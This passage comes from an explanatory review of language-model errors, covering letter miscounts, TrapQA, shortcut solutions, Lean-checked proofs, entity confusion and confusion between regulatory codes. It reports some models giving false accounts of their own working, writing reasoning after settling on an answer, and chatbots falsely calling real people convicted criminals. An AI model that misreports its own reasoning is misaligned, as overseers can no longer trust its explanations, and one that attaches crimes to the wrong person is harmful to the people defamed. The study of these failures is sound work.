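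Errors also cluster in factual prose. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that an unsupported claim was more likely after another unsupported claim than after a supported one. It was 1.08 times as likely in the smallest model of one family, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and 1.71 times as likely in a model with 8 billion.

Chakrabarti's data suggest that larger models are more reliable, although Chakrabarti concludes the opposite. After a supported claim, the chance that the next one was unsupported was 74% in the smallest model compared and 29% in the largest. Multiplying these figures by the ratios gives about 80% and 50% after an unsupported claim, so the largest model did better in both cases. Difficult topics could also produce runs of errors without any snowballing. Chakrabarti reduced this problem by analyzing only responses that mixed supported and unsupported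 claims, but a single response can still contain easy and hard parts.

### Letters hidden inside tokens

Models miscount letters for a different reason. They receive text as tokens and have no direct access to the letters inside them. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, and Kalai and colleagues got answers as high as 6 and 7 from other chatbots. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) explains that "strawberry" reaches GPT-4o as "str", "raw" and "berry". To count the Rs without writing out any steps, the model must have learned how each token is spelled and must combine the counts in one go. When the researchers had GPT-4o count the Rs in each of 7,790 English words, it was often wrong.

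Step-by-step reasoning helps because the model writes each letter separately, which puts the letters into the text it is working from. The model can then go through them one at a time, as DeepSeek-R1 did with DEEPSEEK.

A model can spell a word out and still miscount its letters. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) reproduces an answer in which a model wrote S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y, reported seeing one R, and then concluded that there were two, although its own spelling shows three. In *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025), a reasoning model examined the misspelling "strawberrry" and correctly found Rs in positions 3, 8, 9 and 10. It then wavered between four and three, and asserted that the normal spelling has two. Perhaps the wrong answer "two" appears so often in discussions of this puzzle that it influences models even when the letters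 are written out.

By November 2025, leading models answered the strawberry question correctly, but *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) easily found variations that they got wrong. Adding an extra R and a distracting parenthesis misled Gemini. The paper also presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question, so a correct answer to it is weak evidence that a model can count letters.

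### Conditions that lose to a familiar pattern

When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking because the distance is short, although the car has to be there to be washed. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce TrapQA, a test of whether models follow the conditions in a question when a familiar association suggests another answer.

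The everyday part of the test started from pairs of words that people strongly associate, and a GPT model wrote scenarios around them. Each of the final 500 questions has two options, one that fits the association and one that fits the situation. In one question, the payroll office scans receipts, while the toll agency requires the original receipt for a refund. The user asks what to give payroll. The right answer is a copy, but a model chose the original. The models tested could not use web search or other tools.

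| Model | Wrong answers out of 500 | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44 | 8.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81 | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, non-reasoning version | 182 | 36.4% |

At least one model missed 211 of the questions, and the failures covered many kinds of situations. The researchers designed the questions to mislead, so these error rates don't represent ordinary use. Guessing at random would give an error rate of 50%, so even DeepSeek was following the conditions much of the time.

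A few of the "errors" are also debatable. One question asks how to tell an operator running live supertitles in a theatre that a spare cable is under the console. The answer marked correct is to send a message, and walking over to speak counts as wrong. That judgment depends on an unstated convention about interrupting people during a show, whereas the car-wash answer follows from what washing a car involves.

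Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to how often each association appears in training text, and they also test this explanation on pairs of similar scientists. They could not inspect the training data, so their explanation for the everyday questions is an inference from the models' answers. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) similarly describes how mentioning *The Lion King* biases a model towards Elton John.

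A familiar-looking question can also lead a model to look for a trick that isn't there. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compared riddles with similar-looking questions whose plain answer was correct. Claude Opus 4.6 got 98.8% of the riddles right but only 30.1% of the look-alikes. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, did worse on the riddles, at 80.4%, but better on the look-alikes, at 51.5%. Doing well on riddles therefore does not ensure that a model will answer the look-alikes correctly, although Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on both, at 97.8% and 91.1%.

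### Reasoning that does not match the answer

People often read a model's written reasoning to check its answer. This works only if the answer follows from the reasoning.

Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, gave models chains of logical operations to evaluate as true or false. Each question defined its operation in a table, and some operations had invented names such as TARN, so that a model had to apply the definition. On chains of seven operations, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the wrong final answer to 31 of 450 questions, although its written steps were correct in all 31. When the researchers showed these steps to the same model in a new conversation and asked for the result of the last step, it answered correctly every time.

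In a second set of 300 questions, Claude Sonnet 4 made 34 errors, each time reaching "true" in its reasoning and then answering "false". A prompt requiring it to name the relevant row of the table at every step eliminated these errors. The failure was quite specific, though, since Claude Sonnet 4 did much better on chains of eight operations than on chains of seven, and GPT-4o and o3-mini were almost perfect on both. The experiment shows that sound reasoning can precede a wrong answer, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens elsewhere.

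A model can also reach a correct answer by a different method from the one it describes. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) recounts Anthropic's finding about how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Internally, the model combined a rough estimate, such as "something near 36 plus something near 60", with features that calculate the sum. When asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. That method is valid arithmetic, but the description is a false account of what the model did. The same paper describes models that made nonsensical leaps in hard competition problems and still gave the correct solution.

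Models write some of their reasoning after they have settled on an answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used signals inside open models to estimate when each had settled on an answer, then examined about 168,000 steps in which the text and those signals didn't match. Depending on the model, 37.4% to 75.4% of these mismatched steps came after the answer had stabilised and barely affected it. Replacing the text of such steps left accuracy essentially unchanged, while replacing other steps lowered it more. The percentages apply only to the mismatched steps, not to all reasoning.

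### Right answers reached by shortcuts

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied solutions that skip the reasoning a problem is meant to test. A model might guess a formula and check that it fits, or generalise from a few cases. They call this "solution hacking" when the answer is right. A panel of language models judged the solutions without seeing the correct answers, and the study's headline rates also include flagged solutions with wrong answers.

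| Problems | Solutions flagged, all models | Solutions flagged, strongest models only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy textbook problems | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Competition problems | 28.3% | 16.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions | 37.4% | 26.3% |

Part of the rise from 2.2% to 37.4% occurred because Ren and colleagues tested only leading models on the easy problems but included weaker ones on the harder problems. Among the strongest models, the rate still rose to 26.3%. Across the competition and exam problems, the share of correct answers that the panel flagged ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, an older model.

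Ren and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that human experts found. But the panel also flagged 17% of the solutions that the experts considered clean. If those error rates held generally, the panel would overcount shortcuts whenever the true rate was below about 30%, so the figures for competition problems and for the strongest models could be too high. False alarms must be rarer on easy problems, where the panel flagged only 2.2% of all solutions.

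More importantly, a shortcut is not always a logical error. In one example, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It estimated that they must be near 200,162, listed the primes around that value, and multiplied sequences of six until one product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it replaces the intended number theory with a search. Yet every whole number has only one prime factorisation, so a matching product proves the answer correct. The 37.4% therefore measures how often models avoided the intended method, and only some of those solutions contain a step that doesn't follow.

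Forbidding shortcuts gives a better estimate of how much they inflate scores. The researchers told three strong models to derive their answers properly or say they could not. Under the strictest wording, accuracy on hard problems fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and abstentions rose from zero to 22.5%. The share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the lost accuracy had therefore come from shortcuts, although the instruction also made the models miss some problems they could solve.

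### What a proof checker changes

Mathematicians can check every step of an argument by writing it as a formal proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a language for writing such proofs, a small program called the kernel checks them. The kernel would reject the false equation 13 × 745 = 9,677 however convincing the surrounding explanation was.

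On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the formal statement expresses the hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. Using several checkers guards against a bug in any one of them (Breitner, *Riemann con leche*, 2026). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

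Nobody had to trust or even follow Claude's reasoning. Understanding the proof is a separate and much slower task. The 22 November draft of Rubinstein's guide for human readers ran to 265 pages and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a 940-page prose proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that appeared on the same day as Alpöge's. Readers using AI reported problems in the prose proof within hours, but they had to search for them, and finding none would not have shown that it was correct.

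A formal proof can be valid but prove a different statement from the one a paper claims. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) examines the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an open question since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. A reader who assumed that the Lean file covered the headline result would be making the same mistake as someone who trusts a real citation without reading the source. Google DeepMind likewise warns in *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-written formalisations, that people still need to check that the formal statements match the originals.

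Ordinary prose has no such checker, mainly because its words lack exact definitions and its premises concern the world. A program can confirm that 1926 plus five is 1931, but not that construction of a lock began in 1926. It also can't detect that a condition has been omitted. If someone formalised the car-wash question as a choice of the easiest way to travel 50 metres, leaving out the need to bring the car, a checker could accept a valid proof that walking is best.

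Translating an argument into formal steps also makes it longer. The ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human version is called the "de Bruijn factor", and it is probably very large in some fields, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). People can also disagree about where an argument first goes wrong. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a physics solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on exactly where the first one was.

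### Hallucinations or reasoning errors

Kalai and colleagues note that "not all errors are hallucinations", yet they class the miscount of letters in DEEPSEEK as one because it contradicts the prompt. Hu and colleagues go further and treat hallucination itself as a failure to follow the right line of inference. The argument for naming reasoning errors separately is that they need a different remedy from missing facts. A model that lacks a fact, such as a person's birthday, needs a source or should abstain, while a model that has the evidence in its prompt needs to use it better.

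Logical inconsistencies and invented facts overlap too much to separate cleanly. When GPT-4 claimed that 13 × 745 equals 9,677, it made a reasoning error and invented a false fact to support it. A user who sees only the answer can't tell which came first. It therefore makes sense to call an inconsistency a hallucination when the model presents it as sound, but to count it separately from invented facts.

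That rule excludes some of what the studies measured. The search for six primes is not a hallucination, because the model openly described a method that worked. One model in the study by Ren and colleagues wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before proposing an answer, so it admitted that it was guessing. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the one is a hallucination, even though its sum was right, because the model presented a false description of its own working as fact. The advice to walk to the car wash is also a hallucination, and retrieval would not have prevented it, since the question already contained everything the model needed.

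## Entity confusion and the pull of the more familiar name

Entity confusion means attaching facts about one person, company, rule or thing to another. It has led chatbots and search summaries to describe innocent people as convicted sex offenders.

### Four kinds of confusion

The examples in the table again use Marta Oldenkamp's lock and her cousin Maarten's bridge. Suppose also that Marta testified as an expert in a trial about a flood, and that builders lengthened the lock in 1968.

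| Kind | Wrong answer | Where the detail comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Substitution | "Marta Oldenkamp's best-known work is the Veldhaven bridge." | The bridge is Maarten's. |
| Merging | "The engineer M. Oldenkamp built Veldhaven's bridge in 1924 and its lock in 1931." | One profile combines two people. |
| Wrong role | "A court fined Marta Oldenkamp over the flood." | She was a witness, and the court fined a dredging company. |
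| Wrong version | "When it opened, the lock could take barges 80 metres long." | Only the lengthened lock could. |

A model can give a person the wrong role in an event whenever the person and the event appear in the same texts, even if no two names are similar. Giving the wrong version of something differs from giving outdated information because the model may have learned both versions and picked the wrong one. Numbered rules and stock tickers are especially prone to this kind of mistake.

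In factual confabulation the model makes up a detail, whereas in entity confusion it gives a detail that is true of something else. A wrong detail that fits something else doesn't prove confusion, because any date a model invents as a birthday will be somebody's birthday. The case is stronger if the wrong detail repeatedly matches a closely related entity. A model picking at random from 50 plausible opening years for the lock would choose 1924, the year of the bridge, about 2% of the time. If it answered "1924" in 40 out of 100 attempts, random guessing would be a poor explanation.

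### How models separate similar names

A model receives a name as a sequence of tokens, and similar names share some of them. "Marta Oldenkamp" and "Maarten Oldenkamp", for example, share the tokens of their surname. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its representation, and adjusts those numbers layer by layer using the surrounding text. The surname's tokens start with the same numbers in both names, so only the surrounding text can make them differ.

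In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) measured how well five older models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3, identify entities. They recorded the representation of the last token of each name, where earlier research had found that information about an entity collects. They then checked whether mentions of the same entity formed a cluster with few mentions of other entities, and scored the result on a scale where 1 means perfect separation.

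The models scored about 0.8 to 0.9 on ambiguous names, such as "Oxford" for the city or the university, and 0.66 to 0.8 on entities with several names. The hardest cases were entities whose names looked nothing alike, such as the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés. One version of Llama 2 scored only 0.5 on these.

Most of the separation happened in the early layers. In the same version of Llama 2, the score for ambiguous names rose from 0.38 at layer 0 to 0.87 at layer 8. Mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed at layer 0 and clearly separated by layer 8.

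Two choices in the method probably made the scores higher than they would be in ordinary use. Sakata and colleagues entered each sentence twice and measured the name at its second appearance, when the model had already processed the words that follow it. In a normal prompt, a clue that comes after a name can't change that name's representation, although it can affect later tokens. Sakata and colleagues also compressed the representations, using the correct labels to find the directions that best separate the entities. A high score therefore means the information is present, but the model may not use it when it answers.

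A similar spelling can also mislead a model. For *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) collected about 12,000 real human names that are one letter away from the name of a place, organisation, mineral, bacterium or syndrome. The surname "Adomite", for example, is one letter away from the mineral adamite. Given a text about finding "traces of Adomite" at a work site, popular models classified the word as a substance, although the next sentence referred to "the culprit".

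Twelve models recognised these names as people 20–40% less often than they did popular American first names. The popular names were both less like the names of things and much more common, so rarity may explain part of the gap. The researchers also chose sentences that would fit either a person or a thing, so the models had little context to help them tell which was meant.

### Overshadowing by more common facts

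When asked to name a very famous African researcher in machine learning, the chatbot Qwen answered Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. Bengio fits "famous" and "machine learning" so well that the word "African" had too little effect on the answer. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Yuji Zhang, Sha Li and colleagues (2025) use this example to illustrate what they call knowledge overshadowing, in which common knowledge suppresses rarer knowledge that shares its context. In another of their examples, DeepSeek-V3 was asked who wrote "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures" and named Kaplan, whose paper on scaling laws is more famous.

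Overshadowing can occur when two sets of statements share most of their words. Suppose the training data contain many examples of "Happy New Year" and few of "Happy Groundhog Day". A model that gives too little weight to the middle word will complete "Happy Groundhog" with "Year". Researchers measured this effect by dividing how often a model gave the common answer to the rare prompt by how often it gave that answer to the common prompt, where it is correct. If a model completed "Happy New" with "Year" 90% of the time and "Happy Groundhog" with "Year" 45% of the time, this relative rate would be 50%.

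To control the frequencies exactly, they trained models from scratch on artificial sequences in which one set of statements was between 2 and 100 times as common as the other. The relative rate *R* rose with the logarithm of the frequency ratio *P*:

*R* = α log(*P*/*P*c)

Here α and *P*c are constants fitted to the data. Going from a ratio of 2 to 10 therefore adds as much overshadowing as going from 20 to 100. The relative rate also rose as the shared text grew longer relative to the distinguishing part. This matters for names because, in a question about the engineer Marta Oldenkamp in Veldhaven, "Marta" may be the only word that distinguishes her from her cousin.

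The formula was fairly accurate for models that the researchers fine-tuned on invented facts. Its predictions were off by an average of 8% of the actual rate, or 4 percentage points if the actual rate was 50%. There is less evidence from ordinary training data because few companies publish it. But the researchers checked Olmo, an open model with a public training corpus, and found that more frequent facts tended to overshadow less frequent ones.

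Larger models showed more overshadowing in the artificial experiments, which the researchers attribute to these models' stronger tendency to compress and generalise. The measure covers only pairs of statements in which one is more common than the other, so it doesn't show whether larger models make more factual errors overall.

A model may still contain the overshadowed information. Yuji Zhang and colleagues ran a model with and without the neglected word and compared the probabilities of each possible next token. They then favoured the tokens that the word had made more likely. On their synthetic test, this raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 21.6% to 49.5%. The neglected word had therefore affected the model's probabilities in many cases, but too weakly to change the answer.

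### Choosing between two similar scientists

TrapQA, the test that includes the car-wash question, also has a part about scientists. Hu and colleagues collected profiles of 9,090 scientists with Wikipedia pages, removed the names and searched for the most similar pairs. For each pair, Gemini wrote a description that broadly fitted both people, then added a fact that ruled one of them out.

One question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The options are Edward Witten and Albert Einstein. Einstein won the prize, so the answer is Witten.

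The final set had 2,925 questions. In the main condition, the models received only the description and the two names and had to answer from memory. In another condition, they also received both scientists' profiles. The researchers tested four models, each in two settings, without web search.

| Model and setting | Wrong, names only | Wrong, with profiles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.50% | 0% |
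| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.15% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.22% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.26% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.56% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.76% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.90% | 0.17% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, non-reasoning | 37.23% | 3.38% |

Giving the models the profiles removed nearly all the errors, so they could compare two people when they had the facts. More reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a great deal, GPT-5.2 a little and Gemini not at all. Gemini's lead may be partly an artefact, because Gemini helped to write the questions.

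To test whether the wrong choices came from missing knowledge, Hu and colleagues asked two yes-or-no questions about each pair in separate conversations, such as whether Einstein received the Nobel Prize in Physics and whether Witten did. With low thinking, Claude answered both questions correctly for 76% of the pairs, but it still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those pairs. Depending on the setting, 36% to 80% of all wrong choices came from pairs for which the model had answered both questions correctly.

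These shares probably overstate how often the models knew both facts, because a model that guesses on a yes-or-no question has an even chance of being right. Suppose that whenever a model got exactly one of the two questions right, it knew that fact and guessed the other. About as many pairs would then be counted as both right because of a lucky guess, and those pairs would include about as many wrong choices as the pairs with one right answer.

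For Claude with low thinking, luck of this kind could account for 266 of the 424 wrong choices that came with two correct answers. For Claude with high thinking, it could account for all 66. For Gemini with low thinking, it could account for only 16 of 57. The evidence that a model can know the facts and still choose wrongly is therefore strongest for Gemini, which made the fewest errors.

All four models got the same ten questions wrong in both settings. Five of these were about where someone had studied or worked, and three were about an award. For one question, the correct answer was Jennifer Doudna, but the models chose Frances Arnold, another chemist with a Nobel Prize. The researchers also built 1,500 similar questions about other subjects. GPT-5.2 made errors on 7.2% of the questions about athletes, 9.6% of those about musicians and 17.4% of those about buildings.

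### A model based on frequency

Hu and colleagues express their training-frequency explanation as a formula. In their account, a prompt activates competing paths, each pairing a cue with something the model associates with it. In a question about two people, the cues are the two names. A path's weight is the cue's frequency multiplied by the share of the cue's appearances that involve the association.

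Suppose the training text mentions Maarten Oldenkamp 80 times, 60 of them about his bridge, and Marta 20 times, 10 of them about her lock. A user asks which of the two designed a structure in Veldhaven that is not a bridge. Maarten's path has a weight of 0.8 × 60/80 = 0.6, and Marta's 0.2 × 10/20 = 0.1. If each path is equally likely to produce its own answer, the odds favour Maarten 6 to 1, so the model would name him about 86% of the time, even though the question rules him out.

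In general, the theorem states:

probability of wrong answer / probability of right answer ≳ (weight of wrong path / weight of right path) × (confidence of wrong path / confidence of right path)

The symbol ≳ means "at least roughly". The ratio is quite rough because the proof omits a scaling factor that may not be close to 1. In the Oldenkamp example, that factor could reduce the odds from 6:1 to 4:1.

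Much of the result is built into the assumption that the prompt does not shift the odds between the two candidates. Under this assumption, the words "not a bridge" have no effect on the choice between Marta and Maarten, so only the training frequencies matter. The theorem also assumes that the more common path is at least as confident, so the wrong answer must come out ahead.

The scientist experiment shows that prompts usually do shift the odds. Models that ignored the deciding fact would be right about half the time, unless their preferences favoured the correct scientist. With names only, the tested models were right 63% to 97.5% of the time. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption suits pairs that rarely appeared together in training, and that they adopted it partly to simplify the mathematics. If a model's training data discusses two people together, the model may have learned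 which details distinguish them.

They also give a version that lets the prompt change the weight of each path by up to a factor *B* in either direction. The more common paths are then certain to win only if their combined advantage is greater than *B*². Suppose "not a bridge" triples the weight of Marta's path and cuts Maarten's to a third. This shifts the odds by a factor of nine, which outweighs Maarten's advantage of six, so the model names Marta 60% of the time. This version is more believable, but it amounts to little more than the claim that a large enough advantage from training outweighs weak enough evidence in the prompt. Testing it would require measuring both, which takes access to the training data.

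They tested whether the models simply preferred famous people, measuring fame by the views, length and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia page. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61% of the questions, but every model made fewer errors on those questions. Claude with low thinking had an error rate of 17% when the wrong candidate was more famous and 34% when the wrong candidate was not. When a model had answered only one of the two yes-or-no questions correctly, it chose the more famous scientist no more than half the time.

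This complicates the idea that models choose the more familiar name. A likely reason is that a model may recall a famous name more readily, but it also knows more about a famous person, including the fact that rules that person out. When models knew only one of the two facts, they did worse if they were missing the one that ruled out the wrong candidate. GPT-5.2 with high thinking chose wrongly in 46% of those cases, compared with 32% when it didn't know the fact about the right candidate.

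Hu and colleagues suggest that the link between a person and a particular kind of fact, such as an award or a university, matters more than fame. That would fit the overshadowing experiments, which varied how often whole statements appeared rather than how often names did. This explanation is still an inference for commercial models. Familiarity can also cause errors by switching off a model's tendency to decline to answer, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he didn't write.

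### People described as criminals

Martin Bernklau, a German journalist, reported on trials at the court in Tübingen for decades. In 2024, Microsoft's chatbot Copilot falsely said he had committed crimes like those he had covered. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*, the chatbot described him as a convicted child abuser, a participant in a prison escape, and an undertaker who had exploited grieving women. Microsoft could remove the false statements only temporarily, and prosecutors declined to bring charges.

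Bernklau suspects that Copilot combined his name with the subjects of his articles. This is the most plausible explanation, since a reporter's byline appears on the same page as the account of the crime, but it is still his inference. If he is right, Copilot gave him the wrong role, and no similar name was involved. Copilot can search the web, so the link might have come from its training data, from pages it retrieved while answering, or both.

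The Sipekne'katik First Nation, near Halifax in Nova Scotia, cancelled a December 2025 concert by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after its leaders read an AI-generated Google summary of his life. In Global News' *N.S. fiddler Ashley MacIssac says AI content may have defamed him*, MacIsaac says the summary falsely stated that he had been convicted of sexual assault and internet luring and was on the national sex offender registry. His only known legal trouble was a discharge for possessing marijuana in 2001. He said he could have been jailed at a border.

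The summary had blended MacIsaac's biography with that of another man with the same surname, apparently from Newfoundland and Labrador, according to The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025). This is merging, and the evidence for it is stronger than in Bernklau's case. Even after MacIsaac publicised the error, a search for his name and a town connected to the other man still returned a summary saying he had been "convicted of sexual assault". The First Nation apologised and blamed "mistaken identity caused by an AI error".

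Google did not explain how the mix-up happened. Its spokesperson said only that the company improves its systems using examples where its features "misinterpret web content or miss some context". The search system may have fetched pages about the wrong man, or the model may have received pages about both men and confused them. Retrieval can therefore contribute to entity confusion as well as correct it.

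The frequency explanation fits this case poorly. MacIsaac has won Canada's main music award and has been in the news since the 1990s, so he is presumably the better known of the two men. Yet the system wrongly attributed the lesser-known man's convictions to him. His fame may have helped the system treat pages about any MacIsaac as pages about the fiddler, but nobody outside Google can check this. He sued Google for $1.5 million in February 2026 and dropped the case on 29 July (Powless, 2026, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*), so the public may never see evidence of the cause.

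A similar dispute is still before a US court. James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, alleges that Google's summaries described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that one summary cited Wikipedia for the life sentence, although the complaint says the article contained no such statement. He also alleges that false statements continued until at least late September 2026, long after he had told Google about them. The court has let part of his case proceed, but he has not yet proved any of these claims.

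## Confusion between regulatory codes

Lawyers refer to rules by short codes such as "12 CFR 204", which stands for part 204 of title 12 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the collection of US federal agencies' rules. Each code identifies exactly one rule, but a language model answering from memory relies only on learned associations and can attach the contents of one rule to the number of another.

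### Why legal identifiers invite confusion

The number 204, which the US Code of Federal Regulations assigns to its part on bank reserves, is mostly arbitrary, like the volume and page numbers of court decisions. The numbering does have some structure. According to *Reserve Requirements of Depository Institutions (Regulation D)*, a page of the code's online edition (eCFR), title 12 covers banks and banking, and parts 200 to 299 belong to the Federal Reserve System, the US central bank. A model that has learned only this structure may give a wrong part number between 200 and 299.

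The abbreviation in a legal citation matters as well as the number. According to the eCFR, Regulation D takes its legal authority partly from "12 U.S.C. 461". "U.S.C." stands for the United States Code, which contains laws passed by Congress, whereas "CFR" marks a rule that an agency made under such a law. Swapping the abbreviations changes both the text cited and its legal rank.

Different agencies also use the same name for different regulations. At least three US agencies have a Regulation D. The Federal Reserve's covers bank reserves, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has one on private sales of securities, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has one on certain mortgages. The mortgage rule, at part 1004, is in title 12 along with the Federal Reserve's, so "Regulation D in title 12" doesn't identify a single rule.

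Finally, a section's text can change while its number stays the same. In an archived 2007 copy of *Reserve Requirements of Depository Institutions (Regulation D)*, section 204.5 is headed "Emergency reserve requirement". It is now headed "Maintenance of required reserves", as it already was in the January 2011 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations (2011). Training data that includes both old and new copies therefore contains both headings under the same number.

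Sometimes a rule changes but its heading stays the same. Until April 2020, the Federal Reserve's Regulation D limited certain transfers from savings accounts to six a month. The Federal Reserve then removed the limit, but older web pages still describe it. A model that repeats the limit is giving an outdated version of a real rule.

### The two Regulation Ds

The Federal Reserve's *Compliance Guide to Small Entities* explains that the Fed's Regulation D sets out which institutions and deposits are subject to reserve requirements and how to calculate the reserves. The SEC has an unrelated Regulation D, which lets companies raise money from investors without registering the sale with the agency if they meet certain conditions.

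| | Federal Reserve | SEC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Location | 12 CFR part 204 | 17 CFR 230.500 onwards |
| Subject | Bank reserves | Private offerings of securities |
| Who uses it | Banks, credit unions and similar institutions | Companies and funds raising money |
| Underlying law | Federal Reserve Act | Securities Act of 1933 |
| Typical filing | Reports on deposits | Form D, within 15 days of the first sale |

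The name "Regulation D" can refer to rules on selling shares to investors or to 12 CFR 204, which is about banks. If a start-up founder asks a chatbot what she must file under Regulation D after selling shares to investors, the correct answer is Form D. If the chatbot tells her to report the company's deposits, she will probably notice the mistake. She is less likely to notice if it tells her to file Form D "under 12 CFR 204", because the form is right and the cited regulation exists and is called Regulation D. She would discover the mistake only by reading far enough into part 204 to see that it covers banks.

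The words "start-up", "shares" and "investors" make it easy for a model to tell which Regulation D the user means. If the user asks only "What does Regulation D require?", the model should ask which agency they mean or describe both regulations.

### Rules 10b-5 and 10b5-1

Context helps much less with two SEC rules whose names differ by a digit and the position of a hyphen. Both rest on section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Rule 10b-5 (17 CFR 240.10b-5) prohibits fraud in buying or selling securities. The SEC added Rule 10b5-1 (17 CFR 240.10b5-1) in 2000 to clarify how that ban applies to insider trading. It defines when a trade is "on the basis of" inside information and gives a defence to people who trade under a plan they adopted before they had the information.

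An executive accused of insider trading may face a claim under Rule 10b-5 and defend herself with Rule 10b5-1. A model that swaps the names will write that she "sold her shares under a Rule 10b-5 plan", which names the prohibition as if it were the defence. The two rules appear in the same court decisions and company reports, next to the same words about executives, shares and inside information. The surrounding text therefore does little to help a model tell them apart, although it can help with two people who share a surname.

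Rule 10b5-1 has also changed while keeping the same number. Since 2023, directors and officers have had to wait at least 90 days after adopting a plan before they can trade under it. Earlier descriptions of the rule don't mention this wait. A model that relies on them could name the right rule, describe the defence correctly, and still give an executive advice that would leave her without that defence if she followed it.

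### Which errors are confusion and which are fabrication

*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2026) divides mistakes about legal authority into four types. It tests agents, which are models that can search and use other tools over several steps, on Chinese law. The table pairs the paper's examples with invented ones about the SEC and the Federal Reserve.

| Error | Chinese example | US example | Form of hallucination |
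| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented provision | Article 1300 of the Civil Code, which has 1,260 articles | "Rule 10b5-7" | Citation fabrication |
| Real provision, wrong content | "Article 1062 governs joint marital debts" (it governs joint marital property) | "Rule 10b-5 protects trading plans" | Entity confusion if the content belongs to another provision, otherwise a misused source |
| Wrong rank or jurisdiction | A local regulation overrides a national statute | "The Federal Reserve's Regulation D covers private offerings" | Entity confusion if the model has mixed up two sources |
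| Wrong paragraph | Paragraph 2 of Article 142 instead of paragraph 1 | "Rule 10b5-1(b) protects trading plans" (paragraph (c) does) | Misused source, often through confusion between neighbouring paragraphs |

Errors about which law takes precedence don't always involve confusion. A model that ranks local regulations above national statutes may still describe both correctly. The Regulation D example is a clearer case of confusion because the model attributes one agency's rule to another. The example could also go in the row above, since the model attaches the wrong content to a real regulation.

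Invention is harder to distinguish from confusion in citations of statutes than in citations of court cases. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering*, by Hu, Gan and colleagues (2025), lists "incorrect legal code number", such as citing section 302 instead of section 303, separately from "fabrication of legal provision". But a code numbers its articles consecutively, so a model that guesses any number from 1 to 1,260 will cite a real article of the Chinese Civil Code. The error will look like confusion between two articles even if the number was only a guess. Only a guess above 1,260 will look like an invention, so counts of invented provisions miss much of the guessing.

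Zhou and colleagues found that even the best of 18 agent set-ups made at least one of 27 types of error in 89% of its attempts. That figure doesn't describe ordinary use, because the researchers chose hard questions. For questions with fixed answers, they kept only those that six other models had got wrong in all four attempts.

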